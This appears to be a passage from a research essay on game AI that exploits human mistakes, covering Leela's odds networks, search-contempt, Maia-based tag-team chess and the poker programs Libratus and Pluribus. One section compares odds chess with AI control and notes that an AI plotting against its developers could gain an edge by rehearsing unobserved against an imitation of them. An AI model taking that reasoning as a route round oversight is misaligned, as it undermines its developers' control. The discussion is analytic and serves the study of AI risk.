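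Allie's developers wanted a sparring partner that wins about half its games at any level. In a study of 7,483 games between 2,412 people and several versions of Allie and Maia, the best version of Allie performed within 49 Elo points of its opponents on average. Against players rated 2500, it performed at 2528. It had learned only from human games, but it also used search, and searched more in positions where a person would think longer. Without search, Allie performed at only 2136 against players at that level.

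*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest case of a program helping one weak player while exploiting another. In its form of tag-team chess, each side has a strong program and a weak one, and a coin toss before every move decides which of the two plays it. The weak program on both sides is the Maia network for players rated 1100. To do well, the strong program has to leave positions that its partner can handle but the opposing Maia cannot.

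One of their programs, the "expector", looks two half-moves ahead for each of its possible moves. It works out what each player would do, using Maia to predict the weak ones, averages over the coin tosses, and picks the move with the highest expected chance of winning. Paired with Maia, it scored 66.5% against a team of Leela and Maia, although it scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess.

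The expector's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, giving up an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances per move, compared with 1.16 for Leela. But the Maia on the expector's team gave up 3.37 points per move, while the identical Maia on Leela's team gave up 4.21. Hamade and colleagues estimate that the expector's moves increased the opposing Maia's losses by 1.38 points when it moved next. The expector's moves also reduced its partner's losses, by 0.61 points when Maia had made the other side's move in between and by 1.88 points when Leela had.

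These gains depended on the kind of weak player. Hamade and colleagues tuned a shallow version of Stockfish to the same strength as Maia and put it in Maia's place. Programs built for Maia then lost, and programs built for the weak Stockfish lost when they played with Maia. They had evidently adapted to one player's mistakes rather than to weak play in general. This comparison is close to the one that defines human-specific advantage, but it used Maia in place of people.

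It is uncertain whether real people would fall for the same traps. Some programs built for the 1100-level Maia did badly with the 1900-level one, and Hamade and colleagues suspect that the stronger Maia avoided traps that then backfired. They also tested the expector with models of 23 individual players, whose moves it predicted using only the general Maia network nearest in rating. Its median score fell to 53.3%, though it stayed reliably above 50% for 18 of the 23. Most of the advantage therefore disappeared when the opponent model was only approximately right, even though the 23 simulated players were themselves models related to Maia.

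Predicting human mistakes accurately does not by itself make a system anti-human. Maia can predict in detail where people go wrong, but it just makes the same mistakes itself. In Zhang and colleagues' study, it scored only 12.5% against people rated above 2400. To exploit people's mistakes, a system also needs an objective that rewards the opponent's errors and some way to judge the positions that follow. These additions can be small. The expector combined Maia's predictions with a strong engine's evaluations and needed no training of its own. Leela's odds networks instead build the objective into training by playing against imitated humans.

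## Leela's odds networks, trained against imitated humans

In 2024, volunteers on the Leela Chess Zero project began training neural networks for odds games, in which Leela starts without a knight, a rook or even its queen. These networks trained against a network that imitates human play, such as Maia, so they gained whenever they provoked a human-like mistake. They are the clearest case in chess of a system trained specifically to beat people. By December 2025, bots using them had played more than a million games on Lichess.

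### What the networks learn

For the first year, the odds bots used an ordinary Leela network with the contempt setting turned on. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that the quality of play fell quickly as the handicap grew. When bishops were missing, the network seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the resulting weaknesses in its pawns. An ordinary network learns from games in which both sides start with all their pieces, so its training includes few such positions.

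Larry Kaufman, formerly of Komodo, tunes the bots and runs them on his home computers. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, he says that networks trained for a specific handicap turned out much stronger than contempt alone. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the training games, explained the method in the same discussion. A Leela network starts each game missing a piece and plays against a network that imitates humans, and the two never switch sides. For the imitators, the volunteers first used Maia and similar networks by other people, and later made their own. Each odds network starts as a strong ordinary network and needs between 100,000 and 500,000 of these training games. Kaufman thinks starting from scratch would take millions.

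A Leela network learns from each position which move the player is likely to choose and how the game will end. The strong player, who starts with a piece missing, always has White, so the network learns how to play odds games from White's moves and how people respond from Black's. If the two players took turns with White, the network would learn a blend of strong and human-like moves for both sides. Because the sides never switch, the network can only give odds as White. To play Black, the bot has to swap the colours before it evaluates a position.

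The network learns from the results of its training games how good a position is against someone who plays like a human. A position that is lost against perfect defence can still get a good evaluation if the imitated humans often made mistakes in it. Contempt can't do this because it has no information about which replies people overlook.

Some of the bots' moves look bad. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on Lichess, shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, although this worsens its position and an equally strong opponent would probably punish it. It also shows openings with odd pawn structures that few people have any experience with. Schröder had the same idea for Rebel in 1998, but had to write it into the program by hand.

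In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, Kaufman (2024) discusses a position in which one move gave up a rook and another allowed a brilliant checkmate. He preferred allowing the checkmate, because even a grandmaster could miss it, while giving up the rook was like resigning. He argued that if two moves are equally good against perfect play, the better one has the higher expected result, which may depend on the opponent.

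### Search-contempt

An odds network only suggests moves and evaluates positions. Leela then searches ahead, and for a long time this search undid part of what the network had learned.

The search examines one new position at a time. To decide which move to follow from a position it has already reached, it gives each move the score Q + U and takes the highest. Q is the average result of the lines examined after that move. U is a bonus for moves that the network considers likely and the search has rarely tried:

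U = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. Early in the search, the bonus outweighs Q, so the simulated opponent's replies follow the network's predictions, including the mistakes it predicts. As visits add up, the bonus shrinks and Q has more influence. The search then concentrates on the opponent's best reply, so the simulated human defends perfectly.

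Suppose Leela can set a trap. If the opponent makes the natural reply and captures a pawn, Leela's expected score is 0.90. If the opponent instead makes a quiet retreat, which refutes the trap, it is 0.30. The network predicts that 80% of people will capture, so the trap's expected score is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78, compared with 0.50 for a safe alternative. After a short search, Leela sets the trap. If it searches for longer, it finds that the retreat is better for the opponent, lowers its estimate for the trap towards 0.30 and plays the safe move.

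*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes how the search treats the opponent's turns. The search runs as usual until a position with the opponent to move has received a set number of visits. After that, it picks the opponent's replies at random, in proportion to the visits each had received by then. If eight of the first ten visits went to the capture, the capture gets about 80% of later visits too, however badly it turns out for the opponent, so the trap keeps its value of 0.78. On Leela's own turns, the search still looks for the best move, so extra computing time improves Leela's play without improving the imagined opponent's.

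Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent, varying how many nodes (positions) Leela could search per move.

| Nodes per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

The longer search makes Leela stronger in ordinary chess, since it examines 25 times as many positions and finds better moves against a good defender. Against this opponent, however, Leela wins less often with the longer search, as the fall from 35.3% to 25.4% shows. A test of general strength would therefore have ranked the 20,000-node version above the 800-node version, which is the wrong order for this opponent. Before search-contempt, the developers had to limit the search to about 800 nodes at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds.

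Joshi doesn't name the opponent or give the number of games, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The table also doesn't show that the opponent had to be human or human-like. The method contains no information about people, since the frozen replies come from whatever network Leela is using, after a short search. With an ordinary network, it would model a strong player who doesn't look far ahead. Joshi also proposes using it to train engines for ordinary chess, because it seeks out positions that a short search misjudges. Any information about people comes from the odds network. Joshi reports that search-contempt gained the bots about 150 Elo points against people online.

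Freezing the replies after very few visits caused some blunders, so the search now divides its effort between ordinary search and the frozen replies, with a growing share going to the frozen replies. Mcgowan says that a long search still eventually finds the replies that defeat its own tricks. He suggests adapting a method that researchers used to attack the Go program KataGo. The human-imitating network would run its own small search on each of its turns, without access to what Leela's larger search had found.

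### Results against people

The table below lists the main matches. "3+2" means three minutes per player for the game plus two seconds per move. Leela usually moves within a second or two whatever the time limit, so extra time mainly helps the human.

| Opponent | Leela starts without | Time limit | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Lenderman | knight | 15+10 | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Joel Benjamin | knight | 60+30 | 3.5 of 8 (44%) |
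| Danny Gormally | rook | 5+3 | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Hikaru Nakamura | knight | 3+2 | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3+2 | 9.5 of 14 (68%) |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | rook | 90+30 | 22 of 31 (71%) |
| Jeffery Xiong | queen, for a knight | 3+1 | 14 of 34 (41%) |

The first major test of a dedicated odds network was a match against grandmaster Lenderman in autumn 2024. The Leela Chess Zero project calls the match unofficial and compares the result with Komodo Dragon's score of 33% in three matches at knight odds. If the grandmasters had been equally strong, the difference between the two engines' results would amount to about 400 Elo points.

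Benjamin, also a grandmaster, won his match at a much slower speed, with two wins, one loss and five draws. The match predated the search-contempt upgrade of February 2025. After the first three games, the developers raised the search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 nodes, and Leela won more games than it lost in the remaining five. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* concedes that the improvement could be a coincidence.

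At blitz speeds, knight odds were far too small a handicap. Replying to Ansari in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* in April 2025, Kaufman wrote that grandmasters from the world's top fifty, including Fabiano Caruana and Ian Nepomniachtchi, had played about 180 games at knight odds. They had drawn about 15% and won none.

Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, did somewhat better. He first drew a short match of bullet games (about a minute per player) at queen odds; Kaufman counts only five bullet games by Nakamura against that bot. In May 2025, he played the knight-odds bot. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, says that Nakamura planned to play three games, won the first, lost the next two and then decided to continue until he won again. He never did, and finished with one win, two draws and 13 losses. The length of the match therefore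 depended on its results, and he was talking to an audience throughout, but neither easily explains ten losses in a row. Kaufman guessed that the match would have been roughly even at 10+5.

About two months later, Nakamura lost to the rook-odds bot, winning two games, drawing five and losing seven, although he had the white pieces in eight of the 14. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, notes that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. By then the bot also ran on a faster graphics card, which Kaufman thought helped modestly.

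Even queen odds can be too little for a strong player at the fastest speeds. Restrepo (2025) quotes Kaufman on four games at 3+0 between Leela, which started without its queen, and Jaan Ehlvest, who was 63 and had once been ranked fifth in the world. Leela won three of them. Ehlvest thought he lost mainly because he moved too fast.

In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) objected to fast games as evidence because it is far too easy to overlook something simple at such speeds. Kaufman replied that a strong grandmaster at 3+1 plays about as well as a 2200-rated player at 30+10, and that longer online games make cheating harder to detect. He thinks people lose partly because Leela outplays them and partly because they make tactical blunders, and that at full queen odds there is usually at least one fairly obvious blunder.

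The Jerusalem event of 29 November 2025 largely answers Whittington's objection. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, and played in a chess club for prize money with no opportunity to cheat. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 18 wins, eight draws and five losses at rook odds. Its opponents' average rating was 2166, which gives Leela a performance rating of 2321, but with 31 games the true figure could be anywhere from about 2220 to 2460. Twelve of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings.

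No player in Jerusalem won a game with less than 97% on Lichess's accuracy score, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's, and some lost with 90–92%. The players rarely made obvious blunders. Leela kept the position complicated until they overlooked something or ran short of time.

Time still matters a great deal. Against grandmasters from the world's top fifty, mostly at 3+2, the rook-odds bot had a performance rating of 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the usual difference between human play at those two speeds is about 500 points. Most of the gap is therefore what we would expect when people have less time to think, and only the remaining 100 points or so, if they are real, would be specific to odds games.

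In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat a Leela bot over 30 consecutive games. The bot gives up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that it scored over 86% in the first 300 games, after which Kaufman raised the time limit from 3+0 to 3+1. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the new limit before Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 at blitz, won the prize. He lost on his first day but finished with a total score of 20–14. The bot used a network that the volunteers had trained for rook odds, not for this handicap. A challenge at two-knight odds followed, with the limit back at 3+0. Kacper Drozdowski, an international master, had already beaten that bot convincingly in test games at 3+1.

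Leela's odds bots have improved a lot since they relied on contempt alone, but it is hard to measure how much. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the queen-for-knight bot at about 2250 on Lichess in early 2024, and two years later Kaufman estimated its rating at about 2800. But the first figure is for rapid games and the second is for blitz, which favours the bot.

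*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts the much larger collection of casual games on Lichess by handicap, time limit and the human's rating, and argues that the results make Leela look stronger than it is. People who start winning move on to a smaller material advantage or stop playing, while people who are losing keep trying. Many copy Leela's speed and so play worse than usual. The games are unrated and a new one is always available, so people also resign early. The post's author guessed that these effects had inflated Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points.

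### Comparing kinds of opponent

These results show that the odds bots are good at beating people, but not whether they have an advantage specific to human opponents. Kaufman has described two comparisons with non-human opponents that are relevant to this question.

Kaufman reported in July 2025 that the bots do about as well against a person rated 2500 as against a human-imitating bot that would be an even match for that person in ordinary chess. The following month, Blass (2025), in *I wonder what is the CCRL rating of the leela odd bots*, asked how the bots would do against ordinary engines. Kaufman answered that they do worse against engines without neural networks than against people of equal strength. But they still do better against those engines than Stockfish, Komodo or the normal Leela would with the same handicap.

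One would expect this if the odds networks had learned which mistakes humans make. Bots that imitate humans make the same mistakes and fall for the same traps, but many of the traps fail against conventional engines of the same strength, which make different mistakes. Ten years earlier, Komodo at two-pawn odds had done better against an engine than against a person.

Kaufman gave no scores for either comparison, though, and it is hard to match people and engines for strength. The advantage over people could also come partly from time pressure. A person with ten seconds left makes mistakes that an engine of the same average strength does not, and the odds network could benefit from those mistakes without having learned anything about people.

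A rival explanation is that the bots are better at playing with fewer pieces. In Kaufman's example, it is better to have eight pieces against nine than four against five, whoever the opponent is. The side with less material should therefore avoid equal trades, and ordinary engines don't avoid them enough. Blass doubted that avoiding trades would matter against engines, because many of them don't try to trade when they are ahead. Kaufman replied that equal trades also happen naturally, so avoiding them still helps.

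The project's experience with contempt partly supports this. The best contempt settings hardly changed with the size of the handicap, which suggested to the developers that the main goals were to reach a reasonable opening and avoid forced exchanges, neither of which has much to do with human psychology.

Avoiding trades can explain why the odds bots outperform ordinary engines against every kind of opponent, but not why they do better against people than against equally strong conventional engines, since it should help against both. Most likely, the networks learned both a general skill at odds play and something about people, but Kaufman's remarks don't show how much each contributes. One could find out by training a second odds network against a weakened conventional engine and then having both networks play people. Hamade and colleagues did something similar with their tag-team programs,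 but with Maia instead of people.

The odds networks show that practice against imitated humans can carry over to games against real ones. The developers choose between versions mainly by testing them against bots that imitate humans. In December 2025, they gave the queen-odds bot a larger network that had gained about 50 Elo points in those tests, and Kaufman said that early results against people suggested a similar or larger gain. For Komodo's developers, however, tests against simulated humans sometimes favoured the wrong settings.

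Leela's general strength is still essential. Kaufman (2024), in *LeelaPieceOdds*, compares the bot with Nakamura, who once reached a rating of about 2300 on chess.com in blitz games where he gave up his queen for at least a bishop or a knight. Kaufman estimated that Leela would reach about 3200 with a slightly larger handicap, though he had to convert between two websites and several time limits. If the estimate is even roughly right, Nakamura's long experience of what people overlook matters little compared with a machine's ability to calculate what happens after a mistake.

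### How people beat the bots

Leela's odds networks are roughly best responses to the average imitated human, which makes them exploitable. People have found several ways to exploit them.

The easiest way to draw against the bots is to repeat moves. The bots play as though the opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given handicap. If the opening goes well for the human, Leela's expected score drops below half a point, so it rates a draw above playing on. It would do better to play on against a weaker player, who would probably go wrong later. This may be why its performance rating in Jerusalem was higher against the titled players, at 2417, than against the whole field. Weaker players took the early draws that stronger ones declined.

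Pablo Restrepo drew three blitz games in a row with the rook-odds bot in July 2025 by closing the position with a wall of pawns and waiting. In the longest game, of 125 moves, about three-quarters of his moves were his king going back and forth between two squares. Leela moved its pieces around behind its own pawns and never broke through. The earlier engines Rybka and Komodo also struggled in closed positions when giving odds, though Leela often aims for closed positions itself when it is far behind.

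Most people who beat the odds networks have practised. Ansari, who played the queen-odds bot intensively, found that people have to unlearn some normal chess. They should trade a bishop for a knight even when that is slightly bad, offer a rook for a bishop, and give up the queen for less than it is worth if that leads to a simple winning position. Even so, Ansari later reported winning only about 20% of some 1,400 games, many of them very fast. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, with a blitz rating of about 2470, lost the first few games at queen odds, then worked out how to play and had scored above 50% after about 70 games. The commenter stopped there, so the score is probably a little inflated.

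Opening preparation can also work. The knight-odds bot doesn't avoid well-known openings, and *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes how one player exploited this. The player had once written an article about the Philidor Countergambit, a disreputable line, and steered the bot into it by trial and error. Several attempts failed before one succeeded. Xiong also credited practice, having played many bullet games against the full queen-odds bot.

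Humans can learn during a match, but the odds network stays the same until the developers train a new one. It also models people in general rather than the person it is playing. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that a future version could predict an opponent's mistakes from their past games. The individual models built on Maia show that this is feasible, though the gain in accuracy would be modest.

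### Material advantage and intelligence

Commentators on AI risk have used odds chess to ask whether a large enough advantage in resources can protect people from a much more intelligent opponent. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that it can, and that even superhuman intelligence can't overcome a disadvantage like a missing queen. The essay puts the chess program AlphaZero at about 3500 Elo and a pawn at about 200 points, so AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 should then "reliably crush" it.

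titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, put a similar idea to the test by playing Stockfish at various odds. With a rating of about 1100, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw at rook odds and another 30 to win one, while at queen odds Stockfish was no longer reliably the better side. Critics replied that Stockfish was the wrong opponent, because it has no training in starting without a piece and expects a beginner to defend like another Stockfish. titotal had noticed this too, and suggested that a grandmaster might do better than the engine by setting traps that a weak player would fall for.

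The odds networks proved the critics right. After practising with missing pieces against human-like opponents, they could beat players far above titotal's level without a queen. The Leela Chess Zero project estimated that by late 2025 a person needed to be nearly as strong as an international master to break even in blitz at queen odds. The prediction that a grandmaster would reliably crush a top program without its queen is wrong for blitz, although it may hold for slow games. Both early arguments were based on how well a generally strong program could play with a handicap, and didn't account for how much it could improve by training against human-like opponents.

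But the bots don't show that intelligence always wins. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess ever beat Leela within about 40 minutes when it started without its bishops and knights. With so few pieces left, Leela had few ways to create problems, and the commenter could check each of its possible moves for danger. Extra material also helps people more when they have longer to think. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a person needs a rating of about 2400 to play Leela evenly in slow games at rook odds, and about 2600 at knight odds. In blitz, the world's best players lose at the same odds.

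*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* recommends a game against Leela to anyone who believes that structural advantages usually beat intelligence. It also compares odds chess with AI control, the proposal to get useful work out of powerful but possibly untrustworthy AI systems while restricting what they can do. Leela, like a controlled AI, starts with severe disadvantages. The author thinks this similarity settles little, because the real disagreement is about other matters, such as whether people could tell good AI-written safety research from research that only looks good.

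Practice is another difference. Advocates of AI control argue, in a passage the post quotes, that an AI plotting against its developers would have little chance to practise, and would probably be much worse off if it failed and they caught it. Leela's odds networks learned from hundreds of thousands of games against imitated people, and losing a game did them no harm. An AI could have a similar advantage outside chess only if it had an equally good imitation of the people it faced and could rehearse against it unobserved.

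## Poker programs and the choice between safe and exploitative play

Libratus and Pluribus, which beat top professionals at no-limit poker in 2017 and 2019, learned by playing against themselves, whereas Leela's odds networks practised against imitations of human players. Neither poker program had a model of human weakness, although one might expect such a model to matter most in a game of bluffing.

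Both programs play no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages, with four rounds of betting. A player can fold, match the last bet, or raise by any amount up to all their chips. Before the deal, one player must bet a fixed sum called the big blind. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand.

### How Libratus approximates an equilibrium

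The two-player game has about 10^161 decision points, too many to solve directly. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, therefore had Libratus solve a simplified version first. This version allows only certain bet sizes and treats similar hands as identical in the last two betting rounds. In the final round, it sorts 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups.

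Libratus solves the simplified game by playing against itself, at first at random. At each decision, it compares what each action would have earned with the average for its current mix of actions, and adds the difference to a running total called the action's regret. If calling would have earned 3 chips, folding 0 and the current mix 1, the regret for calling goes up by 2 and the regret for folding goes down by 1. The next time Libratus reaches that decision, it chooses actions with higher regret more often. Over many simulated hands, the average of all its strategies, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint, approaches an equilibrium of the simplified game.

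An equilibrium strategy in poker has to mix strong hands with bluffs. If a player made large bets only with strong hands, opponents would learn to fold.

From the third betting round on, Libratus recalculates its strategy for the rest of the hand in more detail. Earlier programs did this by assuming that the opponent was following the blueprint, a simple opponent model that an opponent can exploit by playing differently. Libratus mostly uses a safer method, which looks for a strategy that leaves the opponent no better off than the blueprint would, whatever cards the opponent holds. In one small version of poker, relying on the assumption raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb per hand, while the safer method lowered it to 10. In another, the assumption happened to work better than the safer method.

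### Libratus against four professionals

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in the two-player game. The four shared $200,000, most of it divided according to their results. Libratus won by 147 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand, or about 17,600 big blinds, and finished ahead of each of them.

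If the hands were independent, luck alone would produce a result like this about once in 5,000 matches (p = 0.0002). On the same assumption, the true margin was probably between about 65 and 230 mbb. The hands were not fully independent, because both sides changed their play during the match, but the win was so large that this is unlikely to change the conclusion.

The professionals also had unusually good information about their opponent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) quotes an interview in which Brown describes giving them a daily log of all the cards Libratus had held. Poker players normally see an opponent's cards only when neither side folds. They could study the logs every night and still lost, so their loss wasn't just because they had no chance to learn how Libratus played.

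Libratus had also beaten the best earlier program, Baby Tartanian8, by 63 mbb per hand, plus or minus 28. It won more than twice as much per hand from the professionals, but that doesn't show it had a particular advantage against humans. The ranges for the two results overlap, and nobody had shown that the professionals and Baby Tartanian8 were equally strong.

Even if Libratus did win more from professionals than from a program as strong as they are, that wouldn't show it had learned anything about people. A strategy close to equilibrium wins more from some opponents than from others, because only some mistakes lose money against it. If professionals made more of those mistakes than the program did, Libratus would win more from them without a model of its opponents.

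### Overnight repairs

Libratus used data from its human opponents to repair its own strategy, not to exploit their weaknesses. In the first two betting rounds, it usually rounded an opponent's bet to the nearest size in its blueprint. If the blueprint contained bets of $100 and $200, for example, Libratus would respond to a $150 bet as if it were one of those two. An opponent who found a size that Libratus handled badly could keep using it.

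Each night, Libratus selected about three of the first-round bet sizes the four professionals had used, based on how often they had used each one and how far it was from the sizes already in its blueprint strategy. It computed a new equilibrium response to each and added the response to the blueprint by morning if the calculation had converged.

A program designed to exploit the professionals would instead have looked for their mistakes, such as folding too often, and changed its play to profit from them. Brown and Sandholm avoided this because it would have made Libratus easier to exploit. They point out that the overnight repairs work against every opponent, not only the four who prompted them. The professionals' play determined which parts of its strategy Libratus repaired, but it worked out the repairs through self-play.

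In one partial exception, Libratus computed some of the new responses by assuming that the opponent would use only the newly added bet size. Brown and Sandholm describe this version as riskier and possibly exploitative. To limit the risk, Libratus used these responses only against an opponent who chose that size most of the time. Brown and Sandholm do not report how much these responses contributed to the result, and they describe Libratus as not exploiting its opponents "to a first approximation".

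### Very large bets

The professionals struggled most visibly with Libratus's overbets, which are bets larger than the pot. Brown says that with $100 in the pot, a person might bet between $25 and $100, or $150 when feeling adventurous. Libratus would sometimes bet about $10,000. Professionals holding the second-best possible hand would sit for five minutes, trying to decide whether Libratus was bluffing.

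Dharna and colleagues conclude that a strong enough AI system will exploit patterns in human expectations as readily as patterns in the game. But Libratus learned to overbet without any information about human expectations, and a simplified example shows why such bets can be good against any opponent.

Suppose the pot is $100 and a player bets only with hands that are certain to win or certain to lose. If the player bets $100, an opponent who calls risks $100 to win $200. The player can then bluff once for every two winning hands, and calling will earn the opponent nothing on average. If the player bets $10,000, the opponent risks $10,000 to win $10,100, so the player can bluff 100 times for every 101 winning hands. In both cases the opponent does equally well by calling or folding, so each bet earns the player the $100 pot on average. The larger bet is better because it allows almost twice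 as many bluffs.

Calling and folding are equally good for the opponent in this example, so the bet isn't profitable because the decision is difficult. Making the "wrong" choice after five minutes of doubt costs the opponent nothing on average. In real poker, hands don't divide so neatly, and players with little experience of such bets may have made other mistakes that did cost them money. Professionals had long associated overbets with bad players who go all in for no reason, but Brown reports that they have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

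Libratus also varied its bet sizes, which may have been harder on people than on programs. In the later rounds, it raised or lowered them all by a random percentage, up to 8%, from one hand to the next, so opponents had to keep adapting. But the method uses no information about people, and it could also hurt the play of a program that rounds bets to the nearest familiar size.

### Pluribus and six-player poker

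With six players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losses, and the self-play method that Libratus used may not find one. Brown and Sandholm still used a similar method for Pluribus. Computing its blueprint took eight days on a single server and would have cost about $144 at cloud-computing prices.

During a hand, Pluribus searches for a better strategy than the blueprint, usually without looking ahead to the end of the hand. It assumes that after the point where the search stops, each player can choose among four ways of continuing: the blueprint, or one of three versions of it that fold more, call more or raise more. If Pluribus chose an unbalanced strategy, an opponent would gain by using one of these continuations against it. All four are based on Pluribus's own play, not on models of how people behave.

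Pluribus also works out how it would act with every hand it could be holding, and only then plays the hand it has. This prevents its bets from revealing too much about its cards.

In the first experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13. It won 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies. Pluribus beat them by an average of 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm developed Pluribus, Elias held the record for World Poker Tour titles and Ferguson had won six World Series of Poker events.

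These results are much less certain than Libratus's. The p-values are 0.028 and 0.014, from one-sided tests of whether Pluribus was winning. The two-sided 95% confidence interval for the first experiment runs from about −1 to 97 mbb, so it just includes zero. Both estimates would have been less precise without a statistical method that removes some of the luck from the results.

The experiment with five copies of Pluribus was close to the conditions it trained in, whereas the experiment with five people was not. If its strategy had worked only when the other players resembled it, Pluribus should have done badly against the five people. It won more against them than in the other experiment, but the difference of 16 mbb has a standard error of about 29, so it could easily be chance.

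The professionals could follow each player's habits, because everyone kept the same alias throughout the first experiment. Pluribus couldn't, because its strategy was fixed. Brown and Sandholm suggest that Ferguson may have lost less than Elias because he tended to fold in difficult situations that he didn't recognize, though skill or luck could also explain the difference. Unfamiliar play may therefore have hurt the professionals' results, as Schröder had hoped it would with Rebel, though nobody designed Pluribus's play to have that effect.

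Pluribus's success at six-player poker is an empirical result, and no theorem guarantees that it would carry over to other games or that people could never learn to beat Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm note that AI systems in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II beat top players at first, but that people learned to beat them with more experience. They suggest that those systems lacked the protection of an equilibrium. Pluribus also lacks that protection, and 10,000 hands may not have been enough for the professionals to find its weaknesses.

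### Playing against a model without trusting it

The other tradition in computer poker is opponent modeling, which is meant to win more from weak opponents than an equilibrium strategy would. A best response to one opponent can lose badly to others, as the counter-strategy to the program A60 did. Johanson and colleagues proposed the restricted Nash response to reduce this danger.

The method assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible against us. It then solves that modified game with the usual equilibrium methods. In effect, it looks for the strategy σ with the highest value of

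p × u(σ, m) + (1 − p) × u(σ, τ)

Here u is the average payoff, m is the model of the opponent, and τ is the reply that lowers σ's payoff the most. The formula gives an equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and the best response to the model when p is 1.

The rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock half the time shows how this works.

| Value of p | Restricted Nash response | Average gain if the model is right | Average loss in the worst case |
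|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Choose at random | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle strategy gets two-thirds of the maximum gain for one-third of the maximum risk. It never plays scissors, the worst choice against this opponent, but plays enough rock to protect itself against scissors. Mixing always-paper with random play, as in the earlier example, would take twice the risk for the same gain. Johanson and colleagues prove more generally that, for any p above 0, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model.

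They tested the method in two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. For each opponent, they chose p so that the response could be exploited for about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand, measured in a simplified version of the game. The table shows how much each kind of strategy won, in the same units.

| Opponent program | Best response to its model | Restricted Nash response | Near-equilibrium program |
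|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | 68 |

Against A80, the restricted response won only 28% as much as the best response, but seven times as much as the near-equilibrium program. It was also much safer than the best response against the seven other programs, winning an average of 11 while the best response lost an average of 318. The near-equilibrium program averaged 58 against the same seven, counting a score of zero against itself, so the restricted response still gave up some winnings against other opponents in order to exploit A80.

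The restricted responses could also exploit programs that Johanson and colleagues had not modeled. They built a team of four restricted responses and used an algorithm that learned during a match which one to play. Against two unrelated programs from a 2006 competition, the team won more than the near-equilibrium program did. A similar team of best responses did poorly. Several programs evidently shared some weaknesses. A system that exploits people would likewise need weaknesses that many people share.

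All these opponents were programs, and a professional would be much harder to model this way. Johanson and colleagues typically used five million hands to build each model, and needed at least a million for a reasonable one. Libratus's whole match lasted 120,000 hands, divided among four people who were changing their play during it. Pooling many players' hands could provide enough data, as pooling games did for Maia in chess, but the model would describe players in general rather than the particular opponent.

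Exploitability can also be a poor guide to how a program will do against people, who may never find the best attack. PsOpti6 was a weaker version of PsOpti4, but its weaknesses were apparently less obvious to human players.

### Exploiting only what the opponent has given away

Brown and Sandholm acknowledge one conservative family of techniques that exploits opponents without giving up the equilibrium guarantee. Ganzfried and Sandholm worked out the main idea, which is to risk only as much as the program has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

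Suppose an opponent makes a mistake worth an average of 5 chips to an equilibrium player. On the next hand, the program can use a strategy with an exploitability of up to 5 chips. If its opponent model is right, it wins more than an equilibrium strategy would. If the mistake was a trap, the program loses at most those 5 chips on average, so it still does no worse overall than the value of the game. The program must count the mistake's average value, because chips won by luck don't provide this protection.

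The technique can't work in rock-paper-scissors, where random play gains nothing from an opponent's mistakes, so the program never has any gains to risk. Poker offers more opportunities because a player who folds an unbeatable hand loses money even to an opponent who isn't trying to exploit mistakes.

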